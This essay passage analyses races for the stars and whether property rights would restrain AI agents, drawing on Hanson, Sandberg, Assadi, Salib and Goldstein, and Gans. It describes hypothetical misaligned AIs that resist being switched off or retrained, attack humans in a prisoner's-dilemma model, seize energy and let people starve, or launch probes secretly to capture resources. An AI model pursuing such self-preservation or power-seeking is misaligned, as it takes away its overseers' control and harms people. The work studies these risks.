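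This way of life can win even if nobody prefers it. Colonists who would rather build lasting cities can do so, but they and their descendants drop out of the frontier, and others take the best stars ahead. Those who fall behind by bad luck but still want what their ancestors wanted will hurry after the frontier instead of settling down. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Resources that support only slow growth would remain untouched, because nobody at the frontier would wait for that growth.

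Frontier colonists are therefore unusual owners, because they control a star for only about a century, use up whatever is quick to exploit and then leave. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter about life in a million years, Hanson also considers colonists who stay. If a few settlers remained at even a small number of stars, they could develop those stars and then fill the abandoned ones nearby. The race selects only weakly against leaving settlers behind, because diverting a very small amount of resources hardly slows anyone down.

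The fastest colonists might therefore not hold the stars in the long run. Suppose nine tenths of frontier colonies belong to a type that leaves settlers at 1 per cent of its stars, while the other tenth belong to a type that leaves them at half. The second type would begin with 85 per cent of the settled stars. It could keep its place at the frontier only if leaving settlers barely slowed its expansion.

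Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that the chapter's assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants, and does not present the scenario as a firm forecast.

### The period for reaching agreement

An agreement among the colonists not to race would prevent the race. Hanson thinks the crucial period for making one would begin when competitive interstellar travel became possible. While the economy around the Earth was growing or innovating quickly, later colonists would have more wealth and better technology, so they could overrun anyone who had left against the rules. Once growth and innovation slowed, pursuers would have no better technology than the people they were chasing. After enough colonists with different aims had got far enough away, threats and rewards from home could no longer influence those at the frontier.

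A strong central government could prevent this if it kept every colonist's personality close to a single standard and each colonist helped stop others from straying. If the standard personality preferred slow expansion, expansion would be slow. Hanson imagines such a government lasting a million years.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes three ways to stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban harmful but advantageous practices, several powers could make a strong agreement, or defence could become so easy that people could ignore their rivals. Suppose someone sees a 70 per cent chance of no world government, a 70 per cent chance of no strong agreement if there is no world government, and a 50 per cent chance of no strong defence advantage if there is neither. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, the chance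 that it does so is at least 24.5 per cent. These percentages are invented, and Assadi does not argue for any particular ones, but they show that a person needs to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the possibility.

AI agents may be better than people at making binding agreements, because they could show each other their code to prove they would keep their word. Assadi doubts this will be easy. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard to understand as a brain. Even ordinary code can hide cheating. A 2015 contest asked programmers to write software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked honest but cheated, and the winning entry could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead. A race for the stars would put more at stake than an arms treaty, and a party that discovered a deception after the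 probes had left could do little about it.

### Expanders who want something else

Colonists, whether people or machines, could win Hanson's race even if they care about more than speed. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with the earliest version of this reply. Two neighbouring civilisations might start to expand at about the same time, one wanting to fill the stars with people living happy lives and the other wanting only to spread as fast as it can. The first could copy the second at every stage, putting nearly all its resources into expansion until it reaches the furthest galaxies, and only then start creating the lives it wants.

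Its probes need to carry only one extra thing, an instruction about what to do at the end. This would add very little to the star maps, engineering designs and software that a probe already has to carry. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. Collisions and uneven distances between stars would cause much larger delays. By contrast, the thrifty colony in the earlier example lost ground because it kept something back at every stop.

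This reply holds only if the race ends, because with an endless supply of stars even the smallest handicap would eventually be decisive. The expansion of the universe limits the supply by moving distant galaxies out of reach. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the limit of reach at about 5 billion parsecs, or 16 billion light-years. The incentive to burn resources would also fade as the last reachable places filled up.

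The instruction must also survive billions of years of copying. Software is better suited to this than human settlers, who cannot stop their grandchildren from wanting something different. A probe can compare several copies of its instructions and correct errors, which leaves selection fewer changes to act on. But error correction only preserves the goals that probes start with, so if rival firms launched AI agents with many different goals, selection would have plenty of variety from the start. Hanson thinks that one or two types of colonist determined to win at any cost would suffice, given enough generations. An agent that kept learning might also change its goals without any copying error.

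The number of generations depends on how far a probe can fly. Crossing 50,000 light-years in Hanson-style hops of 30 light-years takes 1,667 generations. The plan in *Eternity in six hours* would send probes from one solar system directly to every reachable galaxy, and each of those probes would then send copies to the stars around it. Selection would have only a couple of generations to act. The 2008 chapter, however, assumes that no probe can reliably travel a million light-years in one trip. How strongly competition would shape the colonists therefore probably depends on how hazardous long flights are.

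Shulman's reply is a special case of a more general idea. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a case in which AI with goals hostile to ours controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Humans might hope to end up with 99 per cent of the universe by using strategies similar to the AI's. This fails if the winning strategy destroys what humans want. A civilisation that wants a galaxy full of happy people will hesitate to burn the galaxy to spread slightly faster, while one that only wants to spread will not. How much this matters depends on how much faster a civilisation can spread by burning the galaxy.

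### What speed costs

Sandberg works this out for a civilisation whose technology can turn matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, they reach a speed of

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light.

| Mass used as fuel | Speed (share of light speed) | Time to travel 100 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | 115.5 years |
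| 90% | 99.5% | 100.5 years |
| 99% | 99.995% | 100 years and 2 days |

Raising the share of fuel from 90 to 99 per cent saves only six months over 100 light-years and leaves a tenth as much mass for probes. But under a rule of first possession, arriving six months earlier is enough to win the star.

If whoever reaches a star first gets to keep it, the group with more resources has an advantage. Suppose two groups start from the same place at the same time, one with 60 units of mass and the other with 40. Each makes 10 units into probes, uses the rest as fuel and aims at the same stars. The larger group's probes travel at 98.6 per cent of the speed of light and the smaller group's at 96.8 per cent. The larger group reaches a star 100 light-years away almost two years earlier. It also arrives first at every other star, so it gets all of them even though it started with only 60 per cent of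 the mass.

Sandberg concludes that the group with more resources wins completely if each side can see what the other is doing. The poorer group could concentrate on a few good stars and send faster probes there, but a rival that noticed could do the same. Secrecy therefore helps the poorer group. An AI agent with a small share of resources might have a real chance if it could launch before anyone noticed.

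Starting early is less useful if technology is still improving. On a trip of a billion light-years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the travel speed by one billionth of the speed of light. Stopping to gather resources can also lead to an earlier arrival. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources goes straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years to go directly, but can get there in 214 if it first spends roughly a decade collecting material from nearby stars. The richer group loses only because it planned badly, since it could have taken the nearby stars itself.

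Dust and gas between the stars also limit how fast a probe can safely travel. At high speed, a grain of dust hits a probe like a bomb, and the gas acts like a beam of radiation. Once both groups have reached the highest speed their probes can survive, extra fuel no longer helps, and who arrives first is partly a matter of luck. Each side can then improve its odds only by sending more probes.

A head start matters more when rivals begin far apart. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considered a young civilisation that sees another one already spreading. Suppose they are a billion light-years apart, the younger one sets out as soon as it sees the other begin, and the universe itself is not expanding. If both spread at half the speed of light, the younger civilisation gets 250 million light-years towards its neighbour before they meet.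 At nine tenths, it gets only 50 million, because its neighbour follows closely behind the light that revealed it. Faster travel still helps in other directions, but Olson finds that beyond a certain point a higher speed limit makes the latecomer lose more territory than it gains. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) found that fast expanders tend to dominate the universe even when they are rare. These results are about civilisations from different galaxies, which may start millions of years apart. AI agents launched from the Earth would probably start much closer together in time, so their resources and technology would matter more.

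### How much a race would burn

Neither Hanson's 1998 paper nor the later chapter estimates how much of the available matter and energy the colonists would use up, although the paper's title suggests catastrophic waste. If the colonists used only the light that stars gave off during the race, the loss could be less than a millionth of the total.

Sandberg expects the waste from pursuing speed to be small. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a group can get a thousand times as much material by going ten times as far. To launch its probes with 100 million times as much energy, it would need material from a region only 464 times as wide. Sandberg assumes a single solar system could supply the lower energy, and the larger region would still be tiny compared with the space the probes could reach. The exception is the lottery at the speed limit, where sending more probes could use up any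 amount of material.

AI researchers have recently taken up the question again. Those who expect great waste point out that the energy a probe needs rises without limit as its speed approaches that of light. A probe that brakes by rocket must also carry the fuel to do so. Even with a perfect engine, it would have to start out at 3.7 times the weight of its payload if it flew at 86.6 per cent of light speed, and 19.9 times at 99.5 per cent. These researchers conclude that rivals would use almost everything within reach for propulsion.

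Sceptics answer that the last fractions of a per cent are hardly worth having. They add that most matter lies between the starting point and the furthest reachable galaxies, and that by the time colonists in this middle region have slowed down and turned a star into launch energy, the frontier may be too far ahead to catch. This seems right if probes can reach distant galaxies directly. But if probes can fly only about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, and can break up a star quickly, colonists in the middle will still have unclaimed places to race for.

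The case for great waste has since shifted from faster ships to more ships, including warships and escorts. Suppose two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends part of its half, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they spent. If player A spends *c*ₐ and player B spends *c*ᵦ, A ends up with

(0.5 − *c*ₐ) + *c*ₐ/(*c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ)

When neither can do better by changing its spending, each spends 0.25, or half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy equally, as they could have done without spending anything, so each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of a whole one. By the same calculation, ten equal players would together spend nine tenths of the first galaxy. This resembles Haddock's race for the empty plot, where competition among equals cancelled the gain.

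The share of resources wasted depends on the size of the prize. If the two players were competing for ten galaxies, they would use up everything they owned, but that would be only one galaxy out of eleven. A large share would be wasted only if the contest repeated, with the winners using up each new galaxy to compete for the next, and if extra ships kept winning extra territory. Nobody has shown that they would. On present evidence, a ruinous race is possible, but the energy needed for speed is by itself a weak reason to expect one.

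Whether one holder captures the stars does not depend on how much the race for them wastes. A race that burned a millionth of the galaxy could still give all the rest to one holder. Waste can still matter a great deal, however. Sandberg cites work suggesting that the universe's resources could be worth up to 10³⁰ times more if their owners saved them for the far future, so fighting over them early, or using them up for fear of losing them, could lose an enormous amount of value.

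### Why an early claim might last

Arriving first at a star is worth much less if a stronger party can take it later. Hanson and Sandberg both assume that seizing stars this way will rarely be worthwhile. They expect a defence advantage, meaning that holding a place takes far fewer resources than conquering it.

Hanson's reason is that invaders will lose most of their forces crossing interstellar space, while the defenders can use everything at their star. In the earlier example, a colony used all its resources to land a single probe. If beating an established colony took 1,000 probes, the attackers would have to launch a million, the entire output of 1,000 colonies, to gain one star that was already partly used up.

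Sandberg adds that defenders who can turn matter into energy could destroy their resources before an invader gets them, so the invader would have spent resources on the attack and gained nothing. This threat would deter an invader who wants the resources, but not an AI agent that wants to eliminate a competitor. Hanson accepts that long-distance weapons able to destroy a colony might be within an attacker's means. A defence advantage may therefore protect owners better from theft than from destruction.

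Assadi finds it unclear whether the most advanced technology will favour defence. Distance once protected hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands from the farming societies that had displaced similar peoples elsewhere, but only while nobody had ships that could reach them. Distance protected Maine's lobster harbours in a similar way until boats had motors. Defence would have a permanent advantage only if technology stopped changing or if distances were too great for any technology to overcome. The expansion of the universe will create such distances in tens of billions of years, when nothing will be able to travel between groups of galaxies.

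If star systems are easy to defend, the first division of them could last indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that a rule of finders keepers would then give lasting control to whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began. Owners might later sell or give away some stars, but what they had to trade would depend on the first division. That division might come soon after AI began to speed up technological progress. The essay estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could launch small probes to every star system in the galaxy and to every other reachable galaxy. Whoever controlled even a small part of a Dyson swarm could therefore have enough energy to launch them.

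The condition that Assadi counts as protection against competition would also protect the results of an unfair start. A peaceful community could live as it liked without fear of faster-growing neighbours, but an AI-run firm could also keep a million stars that it had reached a few months before anyone else. Since rivals could not expect to win those stars back, they would have more reason to race for them.

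### Institutions that never change

A defence advantage stops outsiders from taking a star, but the holder could still lose it to a revolt, divide it among heirs or change its mind about what to do with it. Lock-in, in which an arrangement becomes so hard to change that it lasts indefinitely, also requires protection against these changes. Forethought argues that AGI could provide that protection.

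The essay describes what a dominant country, company or alliance would have to do to make a constitution permanent. The dominant power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then either give that AGI control over the police and the army or make sure that every military and police robot obeyed the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. Whenever the enforcing AIs had learned enough that their goals might have shifted, the dominant power could reload the original AGI and have it check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

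Smaller powers could do the same within their own territory. Two countries could also build AIs to enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify what the other's systems would do. Human leaders might live indefinitely or choose the values of their successors, which would remove two of the usual reasons regimes change.

The leaders could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can keep power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. Its chances of keeping power permanently depend on whether each stage is safer than the last. If every stage carried a 10 per cent risk of losing power, the government would have about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk began at 10 per cent and halved at each stage, it would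 have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

Lock-in therefore requires both a long-lived ruler and risks that keep shrinking. Risks would plausibly keep shrinking only if technology eventually stops producing surprises and outsiders either disappear or cannot attack. The rulers also need a reliable way to give an AI the goals they intend. A slight mistake in those goals could become permanent too.

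An AI agent that held stars for itself would not have to give an AI somebody else's goals. It would only need to keep its own, and it could store copies of itself for comparison. Keeping the same goals across stars would be harder than it is for a government on one planet. A colony that kept learning for thousands of years might drift away from the original agent. Comparing the colony with a stored copy would reveal the drift, but correcting it would take something at the same star that was stronger than the colony and still loyal to the original goals. If the colony had the defence advantage, force sent from another star would arrive too late and require too many resources.

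## Whether shared property rules would restrain AI agents

AI agents could become much stronger than people, and nearly everything people own is on Earth, without the distance that might protect a star from attackers. Several writers think such agents might still respect people's property if the law let the agents own property too, because they would then rely on the same rules and lose by breaking them. These arguments are mostly about things people already own. An unowned asteroid is a different problem because an agent can take it without taking it from anyone.

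### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat the relationship between people and AIs as a two-player game. In this game, the AIs are about as capable as people, can plan ahead and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people do not want. AIs are property under present law, so a company that finds its AI working towards the wrong goal will switch it off or retrain it, with the backing of courts and police. Either step would stop the AI from reaching its goal, so the AI has reason to resist.

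Each player can attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or ignore the other and get on with its own business.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people do not attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

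The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Their order reflects the assumptions that the winner gets the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of the contested resources, and that striking first is better than defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, but chose this one because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because they already expect people to switch them off. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the game, people may still make the AIs work for them but may not destroy them, and an AI that obeys gets 1,500 while people get 3,500. The AI does better by obeying than by attacking, which would bring it only 1,000. But this peace is fragile, and it would fail if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would then have only 3,999 to share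 with an obedient AI, but the arrangement would require more than 4,000 in total, with more than 1,000 for the AI to keep it from attacking and more than 3,000 for people to prefer the arrangement themselves.

People might also withdraw the right later, since every benefit it gives an AI comes at their own expense.

### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damaged them or their belongings. The AIs would hold assets in their own names, whereas the A-corps described earlier would need human owners. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could make small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time.

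A single sale can be a prisoner's dilemma too. In the article's example, buyer and seller each get a payoff of 1 if they do not trade and 3 if they do. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, so neither side risks trading. If the seller can sue, the cheating buyer gets only 2, less than the 3 from paying. An AI would also need property rights, because a contract is worthless if the other party can seize the proceeds. It would need the right to sue anyone who damages it, because an offer from people who could freely destroy it would amount to a threat.

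Two sides that keep trading can each eventually earn more than they would from an attack. An attack is worth 5,000 but happens once, while each sale earns each side 3. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001.

This calculation ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade, but that is true only if the discount is small enough. When each sale counts for slightly less than the last, even an endless series of sales adds up to a limited sum. At 3 per sale, the total can pass 5,000 only if each sale's value is less than 0.06 per cent below that of the one before. That allows a discount of about 20 per cent a year if sales are daily, but only 0.7 per cent if they are monthly. With monthly sales, even a 1 per cent yearly risk of being switched off would make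 an AI prefer to attack.

Many sales a day would solve this problem, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts. But their model fixes the gain from attacking at 5,000, even though trade makes both sides richer and so gives an attacker more to seize.

Trade does not rule out conflict, because an AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking than by offering to trade. Peace therefore depends on each side believing that the other wants it. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. People would give up some profit by paying weak AIs they could have exploited, which would make their peaceful intentions more believable.

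Some evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both studies involved only humans, and neither shows what happens when one side no longer needs the other.

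### When AIs no longer need people

AIs might keep hiring people even after becoming better than them at every job. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in 30 minutes. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI with too few computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for its main goal.

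Shared property rules would restrain an AI agent only if people do not use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. An AI short of energy would do better to maintain its servers itself than to rely on people, and Salib and Goldstein say it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Unowned sunlight could postpone that danger. An AI that could build solar collectors in space would have less reason to take people's power stations. But if it kept growing until its collectors caught all the sunlight, energy would be scarce again, and by then the AI would be far stronger than anyone on Earth.

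Strength matters because Salib and Goldstein expect the rights they propose to work only for AIs that still have something to fear from war or gain from trade. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40 per cent on average from fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. An AI that was certain to win without damaging anything would have no such reason to compromise.

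Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights they would give AIs. The law could forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. The penalties would have to match how much power the AI stood to gain, since building up power may harm nobody until it is too late. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely.

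### The fear of being next

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, makes an argument that would work even if nobody wanted to hire people. He starts with Alaska, where property outside federal hands is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win if Alaskans fought back. Assadi thinks they hold off mainly because taking everything from one group would frighten everyone else. His argument about AIs runs as follows:

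1. Large economies depend on secure property, because people work and invest less when they expect to lose what they earn.
2. AIs will enter this economy gradually, since for a long time they will be better than people at some jobs and worse at others.
3. If the law lets AIs earn wages and own assets, they will build up wealth that would lose much of its value if the property system broke down.
4. A group of AIs that took everything people owned would show all other AIs that the weak can lose everything.
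5. Each AI would fear being next, so many would invest less and be harder to trade with.
6. If this would cost the AIs more than they could gain by taking people's property, they will leave it alone.

To support the first step, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish private trade and industry. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy was not the only cause.

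An example in Salib and Goldstein's article fits the later steps better. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners then became wary of all Portuguese merchants, because a lender could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had jailed the borrower. Yet the Inquisition carried on, because it kept the confiscated assets while merchants bore most of the losses. AIs that controlled an army might likewise ignore losses that fell mainly on other AIs.

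The last step of Assadi's argument oddly implies that people's property becomes safer as their share of total wealth shrinks. If AIs owned 90 per cent of all wealth and people owned 10 per cent, the AIs would gain by taking people's share unless doing so reduced the value of the AIs' own holdings by more than 11 per cent. If people owned only 1 per cent, a loss of just over 1 per cent would be enough to deter the AIs.

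The argument also requires many AIs that do not fully trust each other, because a single AI that owned everything people did not would have no one to fear or frighten. Salib and Goldstein's game, by contrast, could work with only one AI.

### Objections to Assadi's argument

Filan doubts that the other AIs would feel threatened. They might reason that they still did useful work, and that only those who did not had lost their property. Assadi answers that today's useful AIs will also become obsolete and then live on their savings, like people. An AI that expects this has reason to oppose a rule that allows taking property from those who do no useful work. If AIs could instead keep upgrading themselves, Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too.

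Some AIs might be sure that they would never become obsolete. Filan imagines that these AIs do 60 per cent of all work and weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if they saw people lose everything. Filan points out that the stronger AIs could take over the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which a human conqueror of Alaska could not do. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own data centres, but both accept that nobody knows how easy that would be. The outcome would depend on physical security as much as on property law.

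AIs might also become so good at co-ordinating that they no longer need property rules among themselves. Assadi expects them to co-ordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. Even fully rational parties may hide what they know or be unable to bind their future selves, and an AI built to enforce their agreement could contain a hidden flaw. Better organisation also doesn't always lead to theft. Assadi observes that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man's property is safe. But a government stronger than Amazon protects him, and people might have no such protector if AIs ran the courts and the police.

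The Tasmanians are the hardest case for Assadi. Rising seas cut them off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and they gradually lost most of their technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, the Tasmanians had no central authority that could negotiate. The colonists killed many of them in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi calls this the most plausible case he knows in which taking everything clearly served the takers' interests. He concludes that people will be in most danger if a powerful, separate society of AIs confronts them suddenly, and in less danger if many different AIs gradually join firms and institutions alongside people.

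That is a reasonable lesson, but the colonists' own property system survived. They could trust each other's titles because their law protected colonists and excluded Tasmanians. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States similarly took land from the Cherokees and other tribes despite having made treaties with them. Assadi argues that this made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened later wars. Even so, settlers kept buying, selling and investing, so a rule that takes property from one clearly marked group may not frighten anyone outside it.

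Conquerors have often taken only part of what they could. Assadi argues that people exaggerate how much conquerors seize, noting that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, until 1948, and that the Mongols and the conquistadors did not take everything either. But his argument is mainly about total expropriation, and a ruling group can become rich without taking everything. If AIs imposed a tax that shrank people's holdings by 5 per cent a year, people would have about 8 per cent of their wealth left after 50 years. Other AIs might see this as ordinary taxation. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and non-citizens often cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. This incentive protects people only while they still have something to offer.

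AIs could also rewrite the rules so that only AIs could own property. Assadi asks why they would separate AIs from people, when they could form mixed alliances of AIs and people against other mixed alliances. He thinks that division would become more natural if people denied AIs all rights, and points to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people. Giving AIs property might therefore make an alliance of all AIs against all people less likely. But it would not prevent one, because "AIs only" would still be an easy rule for them to understand and agree on.

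Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly becomes stronger than everyone else combined. In the post, last edited in January 2026, he puts a 5 to 10 per cent chance on AI improving its own software in a runaway process without new chips. Someone who thinks such a process is much more likely than that should have less confidence in his conclusion.

### Why an AI might avoid building a stronger one

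*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) gives another reason why AIs might trade instead of taking things by force. The paper considers an AI that wants only to make paperclips, in a world where any agent can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI starts with no power and must use resources to gain it. If it becomes stronger than some people, it gains whatever they hold, minus the resources it used to become that strong.

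Suppose people hold 100 units altogether, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, and an AI must spend 25*y*² units to become stronger than a fraction *y* of them. Robbing that fraction gains it 100*y* units, and each extra victim yields more than the AI spends to overpower them. It therefore robs everyone, for a net gain of 75 units. If it had to spend 100*y*² units instead, it would stop after robbing half the people, for a net gain of 25.

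Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on another AI that specialises in the task, and gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. This specialist would seek power rather than paperclips, and would soon be stronger than the AI that switched it on and able to take that AI's resources. The paperclip AI would have the same problem controlling the specialist that people have controlling the paperclip AI, so it would make more paperclips by never switching the specialist on. It would still switch on research AIs, because they would lack the power to take its resources.

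Gans concludes that an AI in this position would gain resources only through voluntary trade and could not make people worse off. An AI might even obey a ban on owning property without much enforcement, since it would gain more from rules that protected it than from breaking them.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that more power requires a separate AI with a different goal. If an AI could improve itself while keeping its goal, or build a stronger successor that shared the goal, the improvement would not threaten that goal. Gans recognises this and says that researchers should focus on whether such an integrated AI is possible. Programming a specialist to hand over what it gained might not be enough, because it could keep accumulating power in case it needed more. The argument also fails if a person or a rival firm creates a power-seeking AI directly.

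### The dispute over owning galaxies

The dispute is more heated when it concerns space. *On Owning Galaxies*, an online essay, attacks the belief that shares in a company such as OpenAI will one day be exchangeable for moons and galaxies. It describes property rights as entries in government databases that last only while somebody powerful enforces them. The Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. The essay argues that a share certificate would give a superintelligence no reason to hand over the universe, and that it could also find a legal way to get people to sign away everything they owned.

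According to the essay, a group of AIs probably would not protect people either. AIs might lose less by respecting each other's property than by fighting over it, as countries do with treaties, but people would not be parties to the agreement. This directly challenges Assadi's view that the AIs would struggle to exclude people without making each other nervous. Even an AI that cared about everyone might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

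In a reply to the essay, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that property may not survive, but argues that its survival is one of many possible scenarios. If the AI is misaligned, he says, nobody gets anything. If it is aligned, he thinks companies may have trained it much as they train their models now, to follow a written specification. Its instructions might be to serve users well, obey national law and defer to a company board, much like those anyone would give a good remote worker. There might be little time to replace these instructions before the AI became superintelligent. The existing economy could then develop continuously into the new one, and money might keep its value, since many of the people in charge would be rich and would want it to.

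Critics answer that a chief executive could secretly make the AI obey only him. Alexander thinks this would be difficult, because the executive would have to replace the alignment staff with loyal but very competent people and retrain every important model over several months without anyone telling the government. According to a note later added to the essay, under OpenAI's specification, models should not act as enforcers of laws or morality, so an AI that followed it would not necessarily defend anyone's property. This criticism is fair, but an AI could refuse to steal and still leave enforcement to the courts.

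*Dos Capital* also considers it unwise to expect private property to last indefinitely at the scale of galaxies. It describes this expectation as especially surprising in an essay that advocates heavy taxes on wealth, and it quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls the expectation a "huge, bizarre, and unflagged presumption".

Both sides tend to confuse the question of whether today's shares will still be valid with the question of how anyone would come to own a galaxy. A court could honour every share in an AI company and still have to decide who owned a galaxy, because a share is a claim on the company. It becomes a claim on a galaxy only if the company's machines take the galaxy and others accept that the company may keep it.

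Some people who think galaxies could have owners imagine a small group in control of a superintelligence. The group might divide space into slices and build AIs to stop members from interfering with each other. Existing property law would have very little effect on who got what. The group might divide space according to shareholdings, but its members could just as easily split it equally among themselves and leave everyone else out.

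### Taking what nobody holds

A rule against taking what others hold does not determine who may take what nobody holds. Gans's model shows how easily an argument can lose sight of this. He begins with the world's total resources, written as

*X* = *x*₀ + (everything people hold)

where *x*₀ stands for resources that no agent holds. But when he works out how much power the AI would seek, he treats the resources people hold as the whole of *X*. This makes *x*₀ zero, and it never returns. His conclusion that AIs would gain everything through trade depends on that. An AI with no power over anyone could still mine an asteroid, and the research AIs that Gans expects it to switch on would help it to find more things it could use. Anyone stronger could take the asteroid away again, but only by reaching it.

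Suppose everything on the Earth is worth 100 units, of which people hold 99 and AI agents hold 1. As in the earlier example of a country with a temporary lead, the rest of the solar system is worth 10,000 times as much. If the agents take everything beyond the Earth and leave people's 99 units alone, they have stolen nothing, broken no contract and injured nobody, yet people hold about 0.01 per cent of the total. The Outer Space Treaty's non-appropriation rule might deny the agents title to the asteroids themselves, but under the American reading of the treaty, they would own whatever they dug up.

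Neither of the main reasons for restraint would discourage an AI agent from taking unowned resources. In Salib and Goldstein's account, AIs hold back because they gain more from trade than from war, but an agent that takes an empty asteroid fights nobody and loses no trading partner. Assadi's reason is that theft would make other owners nervous, but taking an unowned resource deprives nobody of property.

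Weaker AIs, like people, could expect to lose a race for the asteroids. They might resent this and support a rule that reserved a share for latecomers. Such a rule would need a new agreement about unclaimed things, which goes beyond Assadi's argument for preserving the rules for things that already have owners.

A shared property system could even make capture harder to reverse. A government that tried to take back some of the agents' asteroids would then be the one threatening property, and every other owner, human or AI, would have reason to worry about the precedent. That worry might protect people's houses and savings, but it would also protect the agents' asteroids.

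Lawfully taking unowned resources could also weaken the restraint on an AI agent. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI rights they propose would increase the danger if they helped an AI grow from roughly human strength to a point where it had nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from trading with them. An agent that gathered most of the solar system's energy could reach that point without breaking any rule against theft or violence. The duties they propose might prevent this if regulators treated a very large claim in space as a way of gaining power, like buying weapons. Regulators would have to act while the agent still had assets on Earth that a court could seize.

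### Richer with a smaller share

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who also makes a moral case for AI autonomy, replies that people could still grow richer in absolute terms, as in the earlier example where their share falls to 1 per cent while their income rises tenfold. They could do so without owning any asteroids, by holding shares in AI-run firms, renting land to those firms or buying the medicines and machines the firms invent.

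This is a good answer to the fear that capture would make everyone poor, but a weaker one for people who own little. People with no land or shares might earn lower wages while AI agents bid up the price of land and electricity on Earth. Cheap energy from space could ease that pressure, but only if its owners sold it on terms they could afford.

The gains would also have to be safe from seizure. Under Assadi's argument, they might be, as long as thousands of independent agents held the asteroids and each feared that its own property would be seized next. If one agent held nearly all the asteroids, that fear would disappear, and people would keep their wealth only as long as the agent let them.

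## Whether first taking is fair and whether AI agents can be rightful claimants

An AI agent that captured most of the solar system might break no law and take nothing from any owner, but people could still fairly complain if it took more than it should have. Philosophers have argued for over three centuries about how anyone can rightfully come to own what belonged to nobody. They mostly had farmland in mind and assumed that the farmer was human.

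### Labour and what it leaves for others

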